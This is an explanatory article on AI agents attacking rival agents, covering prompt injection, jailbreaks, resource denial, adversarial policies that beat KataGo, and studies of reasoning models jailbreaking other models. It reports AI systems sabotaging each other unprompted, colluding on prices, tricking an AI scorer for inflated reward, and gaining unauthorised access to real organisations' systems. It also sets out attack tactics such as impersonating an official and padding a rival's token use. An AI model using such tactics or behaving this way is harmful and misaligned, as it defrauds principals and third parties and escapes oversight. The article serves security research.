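# Attacks by AI agents on rival agents through jailbreaks, adversarial inputs and resource denial

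## What it means for one AI agent to attack another

An AI agent is a software system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for example to search the web, run programs, send messages or fill in forms. It chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Some tasks put two agents in competition for the same customer, contract, share of a computer's time or point in a game. One agent can then win by doing its own task well or by making the other do its task badly. Researchers in computer security and AI safety treat that kind of sabotage as an attack and have studied it under several names.

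### Two bidders for one contract

Suppose a hospital group invites bids for its laundry. Two suppliers, Alder and Birch, each leave the bid to an agent that runs on a large language model. Each agent reads the tender documents, works out a price, answers questions through the tender's message board and must submit its bid by five o'clock on Friday. Birch has strictly forbidden its agent to disclose the lowest price the firm would accept.

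Alder's agent could pose as a hospital official who needs to check that the bids are viable and, over a dozen messages, get Birch's agent to reveal its lowest price. Alder would then bid slightly less. This is a jailbreak because the messages get Birch's agent to do something its rules forbid.

Alder's agent could also manipulate the information Birch's agent sees. Birch's agent estimates its energy costs from public web pages, so Alder's agent posts a plausible price bulletin with inflated figures. Birch's agent trusts the figures and bids too high. It has broken no rules, but Alder's agent has deliberately caused it to make a mistake.

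Or Alder's agent could keep Birch's agent busy. Suppose Birch pays for 2 million tokens a day. Tokens are the units of text, each roughly a short word, that language models read and write and that their providers charge for. Birch's agent needs 300,000 tokens to prepare the bid and uses 10,000 to read and answer each question with a long attachment. After 170 such questions it has just enough tokens left for the bid, and the 171st leaves it with too few. If Alder's agent uses 500 tokens on each question and reuses the attachment, it has used 85,500 tokens to make Birch's agent use 1.71 million, a ratio of one to twenty. These figures are invented, but such an attack only makes sense if there is some imbalance of this kind.

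An attack differs from ordinary competition in that Alder profits from a failure its agent has caused in Birch's. If Alder instead bids lower because it owns better machines, Birch's agent loses while doing everything its makers intended. The distinction is not always clear, since the false bulletin resembles a commercial bluff, and this causes much of the legal difficulty.

### The terms

Birch is the *principal* of its agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses that word for the person, group or other entity on whose behalf an agent acts. It reserves "agent" for the more autonomous and goal-directed systems, but concedes that the border with a mere "AI system" is not always clear. A trading algorithm that follows fixed rules is close to that border. A *rival agent* is one whose success reduces the success of another. Two agents can be rivals without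 anyone having told either to compete, and they may be rivals over the laundry and partners in another deal a month later.

An *adversarial attack*, the broadest term, is any input or behaviour chosen to make a model err, such as the false price bulletin. A *jailbreak* is an input that leads a model to do something its safety training or rules forbid. A *prompt injection* is a set of instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, which the agent follows as if its principal had given them. Alder's bulletin would have been a prompt injection if it had contained a line, invisible to a human reader, that told any bidding agent to submit on Monday.

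Jailbreaks and prompt injections overlap, and authors distinguish them differently. *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI* (Mia, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts a prompt injection as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy of the model or the agent. By this definition, the Monday line is not a jailbreak, since it only redirects a task that Birch had authorised. A hidden line that extracted the lowest price would be harder to classify, because it is debatable whether a commercial secret falls under "safety policy". The wider usage, which covers any rule the model is supposed to keep, seems more useful for agents that compete in business, because most of the rules an attacker would want to break there are commercial.

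Some adversarial attacks don't use text. An *adversarial policy* is a way of playing, learned by one agent, that makes a particular opponent fail. The attack consists of the choice of moves, each of which may be legal.

*Resource denial* means using up the tokens, money, time, bandwidth or storage that a rival needs. In traditional information security terms, it is an attack on availability. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) restates the field's three classic goals: confidentiality (only authorised parties see the information), integrity (nobody can alter data undetected) and availability (legitimate users can reach the system when they need it). The leaked price is a loss of confidentiality, and the 171 questions cause a loss of availability. The false bulletin fits integrity less well, because nobody altered Birch's own data and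 Birch's agent fetched the bad figures itself.

### Why a rival's text can act as a command

A program called a *harness* connects Birch to the language model. It builds the model's prompts, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. At each step the harness joins Birch's instructions, the tender documents, the web pages the agent has fetched and the latest message on the board into a single sequence of tokens. The model repeatedly predicts the most likely next token. The harness then searches the output for an action, such as sending a reply or submitting a form, and performs it. The harness may label each piece of the input, but the labels are also text, so nothing in the mechanism gives Birch's sentences more authority than Alder's.

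In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older weakness in which an attacker types database commands into an ordinary web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a query is the command, so that the database never treats the rest as one. The same fix can't be applied to a language model, because it doesn't distinguish between data and instructions. In his example, a job applicant hides a sentence in a CV that tells a recruiter's scoring system to approve it, and the system may do so.

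Developers can partly reduce the risk by running detectors over incoming text, training models to give priority to the principal's instructions, or labelling outside material as such. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and outside material on a technology that lacks one. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection. He proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a component that an outsider can manipulate into using its privileges for the outsider's benefit. He claims that the risk never falls to zero, though not that every injection succeeds. His argument rests on how current models work, and it would no longer apply if someone built a model that kept instructions and outside material apart.

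Vulnerability to injection matters more between rivals than in most other settings. A company can keep an internal assistant away from strangers' text, but a bidder, negotiator or trader has to read what its competitors write to do its job. Even a perfect defense against injection would leave Alder with many of its attacks. The inflated energy prices are false, but the target is right to treat them as data, and the 171 questions are real questions rather than disguised instructions.

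### How to describe an attack

Studies use such different set-ups that a success rate means little on its own. Readers also need to know what the attacker could access, what it knew about the target, what its goal was, and where the intention to attack came from.

How one agent can attack another depends on the channels between them. Alder's agent might be able to send messages to Birch's agent, write to a file that both of them use, run programs on the same machine, or only publish a web page that Birch's agent might read. Mia and colleagues list direct prompts, retrieved content, memory, tool outputs and messages between agents as routes of attack. They keep the route separate from the objective, which is useful because the same web page can carry a lie, a hidden command or a lot of useless text. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues add the attacker's position in the network of agents, since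 an agent that many others consult can harm agents it never contacts.

Attackers' knowledge of the target varies just as widely. A white-box attacker has access to the target model's internals or to information about its defences, while a black-box attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. Many experiments fall somewhere between. In the public competition behind *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), contestants tried to inject instructions into agents across 41 scenarios: 18 with agents that used tools for tasks such as shopping, health care and finance, 15 with coding agents and 8 with agents that operated a computer screen. In one scenario, the contestant wrote part of a fake marketing email to make an agent omit a message about a critical deadline from its summary. Contestants saw the whole conversation up to the point of injection, knew the exact action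 they had to trigger, and could watch which tools the agent used, but they could not see the tools' full definitions. Alder would know far less about Birch's agent, but it might buy access to the same underlying model and rehearse on that. Whether the rehearsal helps depends on *transfer*, which is how well an attack developed on one target works against another.

An attack succeeds when the attacker reaches its stated goal. The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts in which this happens, or the share of contests with several attempts each, and the two ways of counting give very different numbers. An attack that works in 5% of attempts has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95^20) of working at least once in twenty independent attempts, and twenty is not many messages to post on a tender board. The result also depends on where one looks for damage. Mia and colleagues distinguish an unsafe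 final answer from unsafe behaviour in a component along the way, such as the agent's plan or memory, which can occur even when the final answer looks harmless.

Attacks also differ in origin. Someone may have told the agent to attack, or trained it to win, and it learned that attacking was how to win. The attack may also have arisen without either, as the agent pursued some other goal. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues call this the source of intent, and they include a mixed case in which people set a broad goal and the agent picks the means. They point out that the damage can look identical in all of these cases, but the remedy differs. Controls on users help against a malicious instruction but do nothing about a badly designed reward.

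Of these labels, "unprompted" is the easiest to overstate. Hammond and colleagues report a small experiment of their own in which they trained a language model, Llama 2 7B Chat, on 120 invented documents, including newspaper excerpts and scientific papers, which mentioned that certain phrases can manipulate language models. They then asked it to write film reviews that would get the highest possible score. When they told the model that another language model would do the scoring, it tried to trick the scorer in 4% of cases, and it did obtain scores of 1,000 on a scale that ended at 10. When they told it that humans would score, it never tried. Asked for the lowest score instead, it adapted the trick and got −1,000, although none of the documents had covered that. Nobody told the model to cheat, but the experimenters had included the technique in its training and asked only for a score. The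 result therefore shows that a model can learn a trick from a description and use it unasked, not that it can invent one. The scorer was also a judge rather than a rival. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a closer case, in which agents built on the company's Claude models were given incompatible tasks on one server and sabotaged each other without being told to.

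Schroeder de Witt and colleagues list eight further dimensions along which attacks vary. A few of them bear directly on rivalry: whether anyone can detect the attack, trace it to a particular agent afterwards, or undo the harm. Birch might be able to restore a corrupted file from a backup, but it can't undo missing Friday's deadline or make a disclosed price secret again.

### Attacks on companies, collusion and accidents

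Agents also attack people and organisations directly. Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had reached the internet during security tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its original scan had missed. These incidents were serious, but none was an attack on a competing agent.

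An attack on a rival agent does its harm by making that agent fail. The victim's identity isn't enough to identify such an attack, because Birch the company loses money in every version of the laundry story. Hammond and colleagues describe agents as vulnerable extensions of their principals, so whoever manipulates an agent harms the firm behind it. If Alder's agent broke into Birch's payroll, the harm would not depend on Birch's agent failing, so this would be an ordinary break-in carried out by an AI agent.

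Collusion is nearly the opposite of attack. Hammond and colleagues say the word generally refers to secretive cooperation between parties at the expense of others. In one of Anthropic's experiments, three to eight selling agents with identical wholesale costs each tried to maximise their own profit. Given a private channel, they had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. No seller disabled another, and the buyers bore the cost. Agents can also collude to attack a rival. Alder's agent could split its 171 questions with a third bidder's agent, and Birch's agent would then face a coalition. Security analysts commonly assume the worst case and treat all the nodes under hostile control as a single powerful adversary.

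Accidents are harder to separate from attacks, at least from the outside. Anthropic also had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they set up programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Each agent was only trying to get its own jobs through, but in doing so it denied the resource to all the others. An engineer who saw only the traffic could not have told this from a deliberate flood. Intent matters to a court, and perhaps to whoever has to retrain the model, but an agent whose jobs never ran is harmed either way.

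### Where the concern was first set out

Two surveys from 2025 established the problem as a research topic. Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation in February, sort failures in multi-agent systems into three kinds: miscoordination, where agents share a goal but fail to work together; conflict, where their goals differ; and collusion, where they cooperate but should not. They also identify seven risk factors that apply across all three kinds, including "multi-agent security".

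Hammond and colleagues discuss attacks on rivals in two parts of this scheme, conflict and security. Under conflict, they cover coercion and extortion, including the possibility of hacking another party's AI system to limit its resources. They warn that if offensive skill grows faster than defence, attacks between AI systems could become easier to carry out, more common and perhaps harder to detect. Under security, they discuss AI agents as a new target. They separate the two because they define conflict as an outcome, in a setting where interests partly overlap, that could be improved for someone without making anyone else worse off. No such improvement is possible in a game of Go, where one player's gain is the other's loss, so a player that wins by exploiting a flaw in its opponent has attacked it without producing "conflict" in their sense.

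*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, which Schroeder de Witt and colleagues first released in May 2025 and have since expanded, has ten headings, compared with six in the earlier survey's security chapter. Swarm, cascade and heterogeneous attacks appear in both. In a swarm attack, many agents pool their modest resources to overwhelm a target. If the tender board allowed five questions per sender, Alder could send its 171 from 171 accounts, and no single account would look abusive. In a cascade attack, a local compromise spreads from agent to agent. Birch's agent might pass a planted instruction to its haulier's agent, which passes it on until it reaches agents that never had contact with Alder. Heterogeneous attacks combine agents with different abilities. Both surveys cite an experiment by Jones and colleagues in which a capable but cautious model and a weaker model without safeguards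 together produced vulnerable code in 43% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for either model alone.

Under the heading of exploitation, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues describe agents that monopolise resources or coerce their peers into burdensome work without fair compensation. In their discussion of conflict, they write that advanced AI will make coercion easier and broader, "potentially weaponizing adversarial attacks, jailbreaks, and resource denial at scale" against rival agents. They say they set out to describe threats that the structure of such systems permits but that few people have yet seen in practice, so the survey is useful for identifying possible attacks but is poor evidence of how often they happen.

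## Go programs beaten by opponents trained to exploit them

Games give firmer evidence about attacks on rivals than surveys can, because every game has a result and researchers can play thousands of them. Between 2019 and 2024, the computer scientist Adam Gleave and various co-authors used games to show that a very strong agent can lose to a weak one trained only to beat it. Gleave did this work first at Berkeley and later at the research institute FAR.AI.

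### Simulated robots

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) worked with pairs of simulated humanoid robots. In one game, You Shall Not Pass, a blocker tries to stop a runner from reaching a finish line. Other researchers had already trained both players by self-play, in which agents improve by playing against each other's earlier versions. Gleave and colleagues froze the runner so that it could no longer learn, then trained a new blocker against it. The new blocker controlled only its own joints. It could not read the runner's network or alter its sensors, so it could influence what the runner saw only by moving. Similarly, a trader can't edit a competitor's market data but can place orders that show up there.

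Freezing the victim's policy simplifies the attacker's problem. The next state of the game depends on the current state *s*, the attacker's action *a* and the victim's action *v*. If *v* always comes from a fixed policy, the next state depends, apart from chance, only on *s* and *a*. The victim is then part of the environment, so the attacker can look for the best response by ordinary trial and error.

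The new blocker was rewarded only for winning and trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the runner's training. It never learned to stand up and instead dropped to the ground in a contorted heap, and the runner fell over without being touched. The blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normal opponent.

Gleave and colleagues suspected that seeing the blocker's posture was disrupting the runner's network. To test this, they replaced the runner's reading of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical value. With this mask, the runner lost 78% of games against a normal blocker, up from 47%, but won 99% against the adversary.

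A blocker that moved at random, or one that lay limp, beat the same runner less than 1% of the time, so the adversary's success came from the particular postures it had found, not from strangeness alone. The adversary did less well where it had less freedom. In a sumo game, where falling over means losing, it knelt in the middle of the ring. One of three victims toppled over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but normal opponents did better than the adversary against the other two. Four-legged robots, whose position takes fewer numbers to describe, were harder still to exploit. However, *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports the same weakness even in simple settings where the victim could see everything.

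### The attack on KataGo

The robots weren't especially good at their sports, so a more capable agent might not have had the same weaknesses. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. In Go, two players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then looks ahead through possible continuations. The number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. With no search, KataGo plays like a weak professional, and Wang and colleagues estimate that above 128 visits it is better than any human.

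Theory also gave reason to expect KataGo to be hard to exploit. Idealised forms of self-play converge on a Nash equilibrium, and in a two-player game with one winner, no opponent can exploit a player who follows one. An agent's *exploitability* is how much better its most effective opponent does against it than any opponent could do against perfect play. Nobody can calculate this for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. But a perfect player that took each colour equally often would lose at most half its games to anyone, so an opponent that beats an agent more often than that under the same conditions gives a lower bound on the agent's exploitability.

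The attackers could submit any position to KataGo's network and read the output, but they could not see its weights. They trained an adversary, a much smaller network that at first played at random, in games against frozen copies of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not imitate it. When the adversary looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. An adversary that loses every game learns very little, so the training started with early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones, then to ones that searched more, as the adversary's win rate rose.

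Wang and colleagues trained their first adversary with the equivalent of 20.4 days of computing on one Nvidia V100 processor, or 0.13% of KataGo's training compute. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass while behind on points. A game ends when both players pass. Human players would normally agree to remove the adversary's hopeless stones before counting, but Wang and colleagues defend the result because KataGo had trained and was playing under rules that leave those stones on the board. They then barred KataGo from passing at such moments, which made the adversary lose every game, and repeated the training process.

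This produced a much more serious attack. Training the new adversary took about 1.01 million games and 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary won all 1,000 games when KataGo played without search, and 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It won 82% of 50 games at 1 million visits and 72% of 50 at 10 million, a setting at which KataGo takes over an hour per move on a high-end home computer.

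The adversary wins by exploiting what Go players now call a cyclic group. It places a small group of stones that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it, joining its own stones into a ring. The adversary then slowly encloses the ring from outside, which can take more than 100 moves. For most of that time, KataGo could save its stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find. But its network misjudges groups that form a loop, and it typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until just before it loses the ring.

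Search helps KataGo only if it extends far enough ahead to reveal the loss. In games that KataGo lost at 10 million visits, its deciding mistake came on average 8.4 moves before the earliest possible capture, compared with 6.4 when an earlier version of the adversary played against a KataGo with far less search. With extra training, the adversary had apparently learned to set its traps further ahead. Half a million visits were enough for KataGo to find a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had gone wrong with 1,600. But when Wang and colleagues gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions from games it had lost at 1 million, it chose a losing move in all five.

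### Who else could beat it, and who could not

The adversary is bad at Go. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it held the rank of a beginner. No single ranking by strength can predict who will win, because a beginner can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats every human who plays it in the normal way.

The adversary rarely beat programs it had not trained against, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Even those rates are remarkable, since the best human players almost never beat either program. Human players had much more success with the idea behind the attack. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the same server, without computer help. He also won after giving it a nine-stone head start,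 which would make a human professional virtually certain to beat anyone. Other players have since used the ring against several more programs.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a forum explainer of the attack, uses such wins to argue for the claim in its title. Whether that claim is right depends on what "superhuman" means. Against opponents who play normal Go, KataGo is still far better than any person. But the attack showed that a program's average strength is a poor guide to its worst-case performance, and a rival can deliberately seek out the worst case.

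### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of the program's practice games from positions with rings. By May 2023 the original adversary could hardly win. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and its win rate recovered to 47% at 4,096 visits.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later networks with this defence and built two defences of their own. The first used nine rounds of training, and in each round a version of KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, then a new adversary learned to beat that version. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. Wu had suggested that the convolutional design might be why KataGo misread large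 rings. The table gives Tseng and colleagues' results for newly trained adversaries against each defence.

| Defended program | New adversary | Victim's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's compute as a share of victim's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo with ring positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| The same network | ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo with more such positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
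| Nine rounds of attack and defence | adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| The same network | adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The gift attack was the only one that did not use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets its opponent capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then prevents KataGo from capturing one in return. Wu added positions from this attack and from the December ring attack to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the gift attack's win rate fell from 91% to zero and the ring attack's fell from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then started from an older adversary and needed only 293 more GPU-days to produce the larger ring.

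Known attacks were therefore easy to block, but the protection did not extend to close variants. The rings look nearly identical to a human, and an amateur can defend against all of them almost every time. The defences did make attacks harder, and the separately trained adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. Nine rounds of defence also weakened the network's ordinary play, and it lost 66% of games at equal search to the network that Tseng and colleagues had started from.

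The attack on the vision transformer program shows that the convolutional design was not the cause of the weakness, especially as the original adversary won 2.5% of games against the new program without retraining. It doesn't show that such a program can be beaten with little compute, because the attacker, counting the earlier training it built on, used several times more compute than its victim, which trained for only 563 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays copies of itself may never see the positions it misjudges. They suggest training against a more varied population of opponents, or letting the victim keep learning while under attack, but they tested neither.

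### Work since 2024

The newest KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024. They did not test the larger, stronger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing that month, so the win rates they report may not apply to the program today.

Because training an adversary takes a lot of computation, later research has looked for less demanding ways to find such failures. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) contrasts the KataGo attack with MADRID, a method that trains no opponent and instead searches directly for varied situations in which an agent does badly. When agents have reasons to cooperate, an agent rewarded for its partner's failure may sabotage the game for both. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) presents a method meant to prevent this, and claims that it both finds real weaknesses in existing agents and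 trains sturdier ones. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies attacks through a neutral party, which would matter in a market where a rival can act through a third firm. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studies adversaries that take away some of a self-play agent's available actions.

### Practice against a fixed target

The KataGo adversary played about a million practice games against an opponent that never changed, and it learned the result of every one. The bidding agents in the laundry tender would not have these advantages. Alder's agent meets Birch's agent once, over a few days, and may never find out why it won or lost. If Birch's agent noticed a hundred strange conversations, Birch could also change the agent's instructions or block the sender.

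Deployed systems are often fixed targets too. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that further learning can't introduce new faults. Language models also usually keep the same weights between releases. If Alder rehearses on a rented copy of the model behind Birch's agent, Birch will see only the finished attack. But Alder's copy would lack Birch's instructions, memory and harness, and the low win rates against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo suggest that such differences can remove most of an attacker's advantage. Pelrine's wins suggest that an attacker keeps more of its advantage when it understands the weakness and can adapt the attack to a new opponent. A language-model attacker may be able to do some of this adapting during the conversation, by learning from its target's replies.

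The compute required also limits the comparison. Almost no business rival could obtain 14 per cent of the compute used to train a leading language model, although the passing trick needed only about a thousandth of KataGo's. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues see Go as one of the easier settings in which to build a robust agent, because an attacker can only make legal moves and the defender is ordinarily so skilled. An agent that has to read whatever its competitors write has neither advantage.

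## Language models set to break other language models

A language model can attack another model without the million practice games that the KataGo adversary needed, because it already writes fluently and can read the target's answer before it tries again. Two methods from 2023, PAIR and TAP, automated this process. In PAIR, an attacking model repeatedly rewrites a jailbreak in response to the target's answers. In TAP, it explores a tree of possible attacks and drops the weak branches. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) describes both methods as forerunners of its own work.

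Two later experiments gave the attacking model more freedom. In one, attackers got the most harmful kind of answer to 97% of the requests they worked on. In the other, they won between 8% and 17% of their contests, depending on the target. Most of the gap comes from how the researchers counted, and some from what they asked the attackers to achieve.

### Four reasoning models against nine targets

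In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Reasoning models work through a problem in a draft before they answer. The targets could not see these drafts, so the attackers could plan in them. Each attacker talked to nine targets, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet. The study first appeared as a preprint in August 2025, so none of these models is newer than mid-2025.

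The researchers prepared 70 requests that the targets should refuse, ten in each of seven areas such as cybercrime, poison and weapons. The attacker received one request as its goal, along with advice on persuasion and on what to do after a refusal. When the researchers gave it only a brief order to jailbreak the target, the attacker didn't seem able to do it. The conversation opened with a greeting and ran for ten turns without human help. Unlike in PAIR, the target saw the whole conversation, so an attacker could start with harmless questions and build on the answers.

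Three language models acted as judges and scored every reply from 0 to 5 for harm, where 5 meant instructions detailed enough for a layperson to follow. Every attacker tried each request on every target, which produced 36 conversations and 360 replies per request. A request counted as a success if at least one of those replies scored 5. This happened for 68 of the 70 requests, an overall success rate of 97.14%.

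The same rule applies to the rates for individual models. Among the attackers, DeepSeek-R1 got a top-scoring answer from at least one target on 90% of the requests, Grok 3 Mini on 87%, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 71% and Qwen3 235B on 12.86%. The targets differed too much for an average to describe any one of them well. DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a top-scoring answer on 90% of the requests, GPT-4o on 61%, o4-mini on 34% and Claude 4 Sonnet on 2.86%, or two requests out of 70.

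Qwen3 235B failed mostly because it revealed its plans, often telling the target which questions it was about to ask. It also sometimes got confused about its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 tended to stop once it had succeeded, in some cases because it recognised the answer as harmful. Grok 3 Mini kept asking for more detail. The most common strategies were flattery, which appeared in 85% of the attackers' messages, and claims of an educational or hypothetical purpose, which appeared in about two thirds. Most of these strategies were already in the advice the attackers had received, and Hagendorff and colleagues saw little creativity beyond that.

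### How much the conversation and the reasoning contributed

To check that the conversations caused the failures, the researchers put each request directly to each target. DeepSeek-V3 again did worst, but it gave a top-scoring answer to only three of the 70 requests (4.28%). The comparison somewhat favors the attackers, since a target had 40 chances to fail on each request in the main experiment and far fewer here. Still, the difference between three requests and 63 is probably too large to be explained by extra tries alone.

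The evidence that reasoning matters is weaker. Hagendorff and colleagues gave the same instructions to DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, and had it attack all nine targets with ten of the requests. Only 4 of 900 replies reached the top score, and the researchers conclude that reasoning is essential to a high success rate. But the average harm score in that test was 0.885, compared with 0.55 for Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, in the main experiment. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different sets of requests, but it suggests that a model that can reason is not necessarily a good attacker. A test of one non-reasoning model is also weak evidence that reasoning is essential.

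Hagendorff and colleagues also warn of an "alignment regression", in which each generation of more capable models erodes the safety of earlier models. Their experiment didn't compare successive generations of attacking models, so this is more a forecast than a finding, though work from late 2026 gives it some support.

The scores seem fairly reliable. The judges' intraclass correlation, which measures how closely their ratings agree, averaged 0.883, where 1 is perfect. Their agreement on the exact score, corrected for chance, was only moderate at 0.516, which matters because a 4 counts as a failure and a 5 as a success. The three researchers also rated 100 replies, and their average ratings matched the judges' very closely (0.925). Some roles overlapped, as Gemini 2.5 Flash served as attacker, target and judge, and Grok 3 drafted the requests and served as target and judge.

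### Security Arena

Jain and colleagues tested newer models on tasks closer to ordinary office work. Their benchmark, Security Arena, has 21 scenarios. In each, a defending model has a job and a rule to follow, and the attacker controls one piece of the text the defender reads. One defender decides whether to accept papers for a conference, and the attacker writes an author's rebuttal. Another sells goods in a game, and the attacker tries to get an item for free. A program checks whether the defender broke the rule, for example by accepting the paper or setting a price of zero.

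A contest, which Jain and colleagues call a battle, lasts up to 15 rounds and ends as soon as the attacker succeeds. The attacker keeps a record of its earlier attempts, the defender's replies and the scorer's feedback, but the defender starts each round with no record of earlier ones. The same conditions would hold if Alder's agent could open a new conversation with Birch's agent whenever an attempt failed.

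Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked all three models, including themselves. Each pairing had five battles per scenario, for a total of 945. Counting only the first round, the success rate was zero against Opus and GPT-5.4 and 1% against Gemini, so a test that allowed a single attempt would have made all three models look nearly immune. By round 15, the rate had reached 7.9% against Opus, 9.5% against GPT-5.4 and 16.8% against Gemini, and it was still rising. The difference between Opus and GPT-5.4 could easily be chance.

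Opus and Gemini have opposite weaknesses, which the totals don't show. In one scenario, a coding assistant has a previous user's password in its context and must not reveal it. In another set of battles that Jain and colleagues ran to check this result, attackers got the password from Opus in 30 of 60 battles, from GPT-5.4 in 6 and from Gemini in 3. In the conference scenario, Gemini accepted the paper in 26 of 60 battles, GPT-5.4 in 1 and Opus in none. The transcripts suggest that the two models failed in different ways. Opus refused to share any credentials but then printed the password while explaining a point about formatting. Gemini accepted forged review scores that the attacker had put into the rebuttal.

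The results are mixed for a business with a secret to protect. In the scenario most like the laundry tender, an assistant must keep a salary band confidential, much as Birch's agent must keep its lowest price secret. No attacker succeeded in that scenario in 45 battles. But the game merchant, which faced attackers posing as someone in authority, gave its goods away in 12 of 45.

### Why the headline rates differ

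Hagendorff and colleagues counted a request as broken if any attacker got a top-scoring answer from any target, while Jain and colleagues counted individual battles. Security Arena's detailed results can also be counted by the looser rule. The number of chances is similar, with 45 battles per scenario in Security Arena and 36 conversations per harmful request in the Hagendorff experiment. The table shows both experiments counted in several ways.

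| What counts as a success | Harmful requests, mid-2025 models | Security Arena, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any attacker breaks any target on the task | 68 of 70 (97%) | 15 of 21 (71%) |
| Any attacker breaks the weakest target on the task | DeepSeek-V3: 63 of 70 (90%) | Gemini 2.5 Pro: 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Any attacker breaks the strongest target on the task | Claude 4 Sonnet: 2 of 70 (3%) | Claude Opus 4.6: 7 of 21 (33%) |
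| A single reply breaks the rule | 2% to 8%, depending on subject | 108 of 13,189 (0.8%) |

Security Arena's success rate was 11% across all 945 battles, but 71% when counted by task, which is much closer to the other experiment's 97%. When that other experiment is counted by reply, the share with a top score ranged from only 2.3% for requests about drugs to 7.9% for cybercrime. The reply figures aren't strictly comparable between the two experiments, because a battle in Security Arena stopped at the first success, while the other experiment's conversations continued.

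Newer models probably account for some of what remains, but the row for the strongest target does not show steady progress. Attacks succeeded on 3% of the harmful requests against Claude 4 Sonnet, and in a third of the Security Arena scenarios against Claude Opus 4.6, a later model from the same company. Opus faced more battles per task, which gave it more chances to fail, but the tasks also differed in kind. Developers put much of their safety training into refusing requests for things like weapons instructions, but they cannot train a model in advance on every firm's rules about referral codes or expense claims, which are the rules a business rival would want it to break.

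The scoring also differed. A program that looks for a fixed string or verdict is consistent, but it can be too strict or too lenient. In one Security Arena scenario, a support assistant must keep a certain referral code out of its replies. The program counted an attack as successful if the code appeared in any draft, even a reply to the attacker's own message, where it would harm nobody else. This scenario supplied 30 of the 108 successes. In a code-review scenario, the program marked some defenders as failing because they approved code that the attacker had already repaired. Jain and colleagues report that the total falls to 97 if such approvals don't count, and rises to 152 if any appearance of a protected string counts. The overall success rate is therefore between 10% and 16%, depending on the definition of a failure.

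### Learning from the target's replies

Jain and colleagues also tested whether an attacker can learn enough during a single contest to win it, using three scenarios with Opus and GPT-5.4 on both sides. Attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the target's replies won 13 of 36 battles. Attackers without that history won none of 36, even though they also had 15 attempts. Opus won 11 of the 13 battles, so models may differ a lot in how well they use the history.

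The attackers with a history also saw the scorer's feedback, and the test doesn't separate their effects. Alder's agent would see Birch's replies, which would show whether it had obtained the lowest price. But it might not be able to tell whether it had made Birch's agent submit a bid late.

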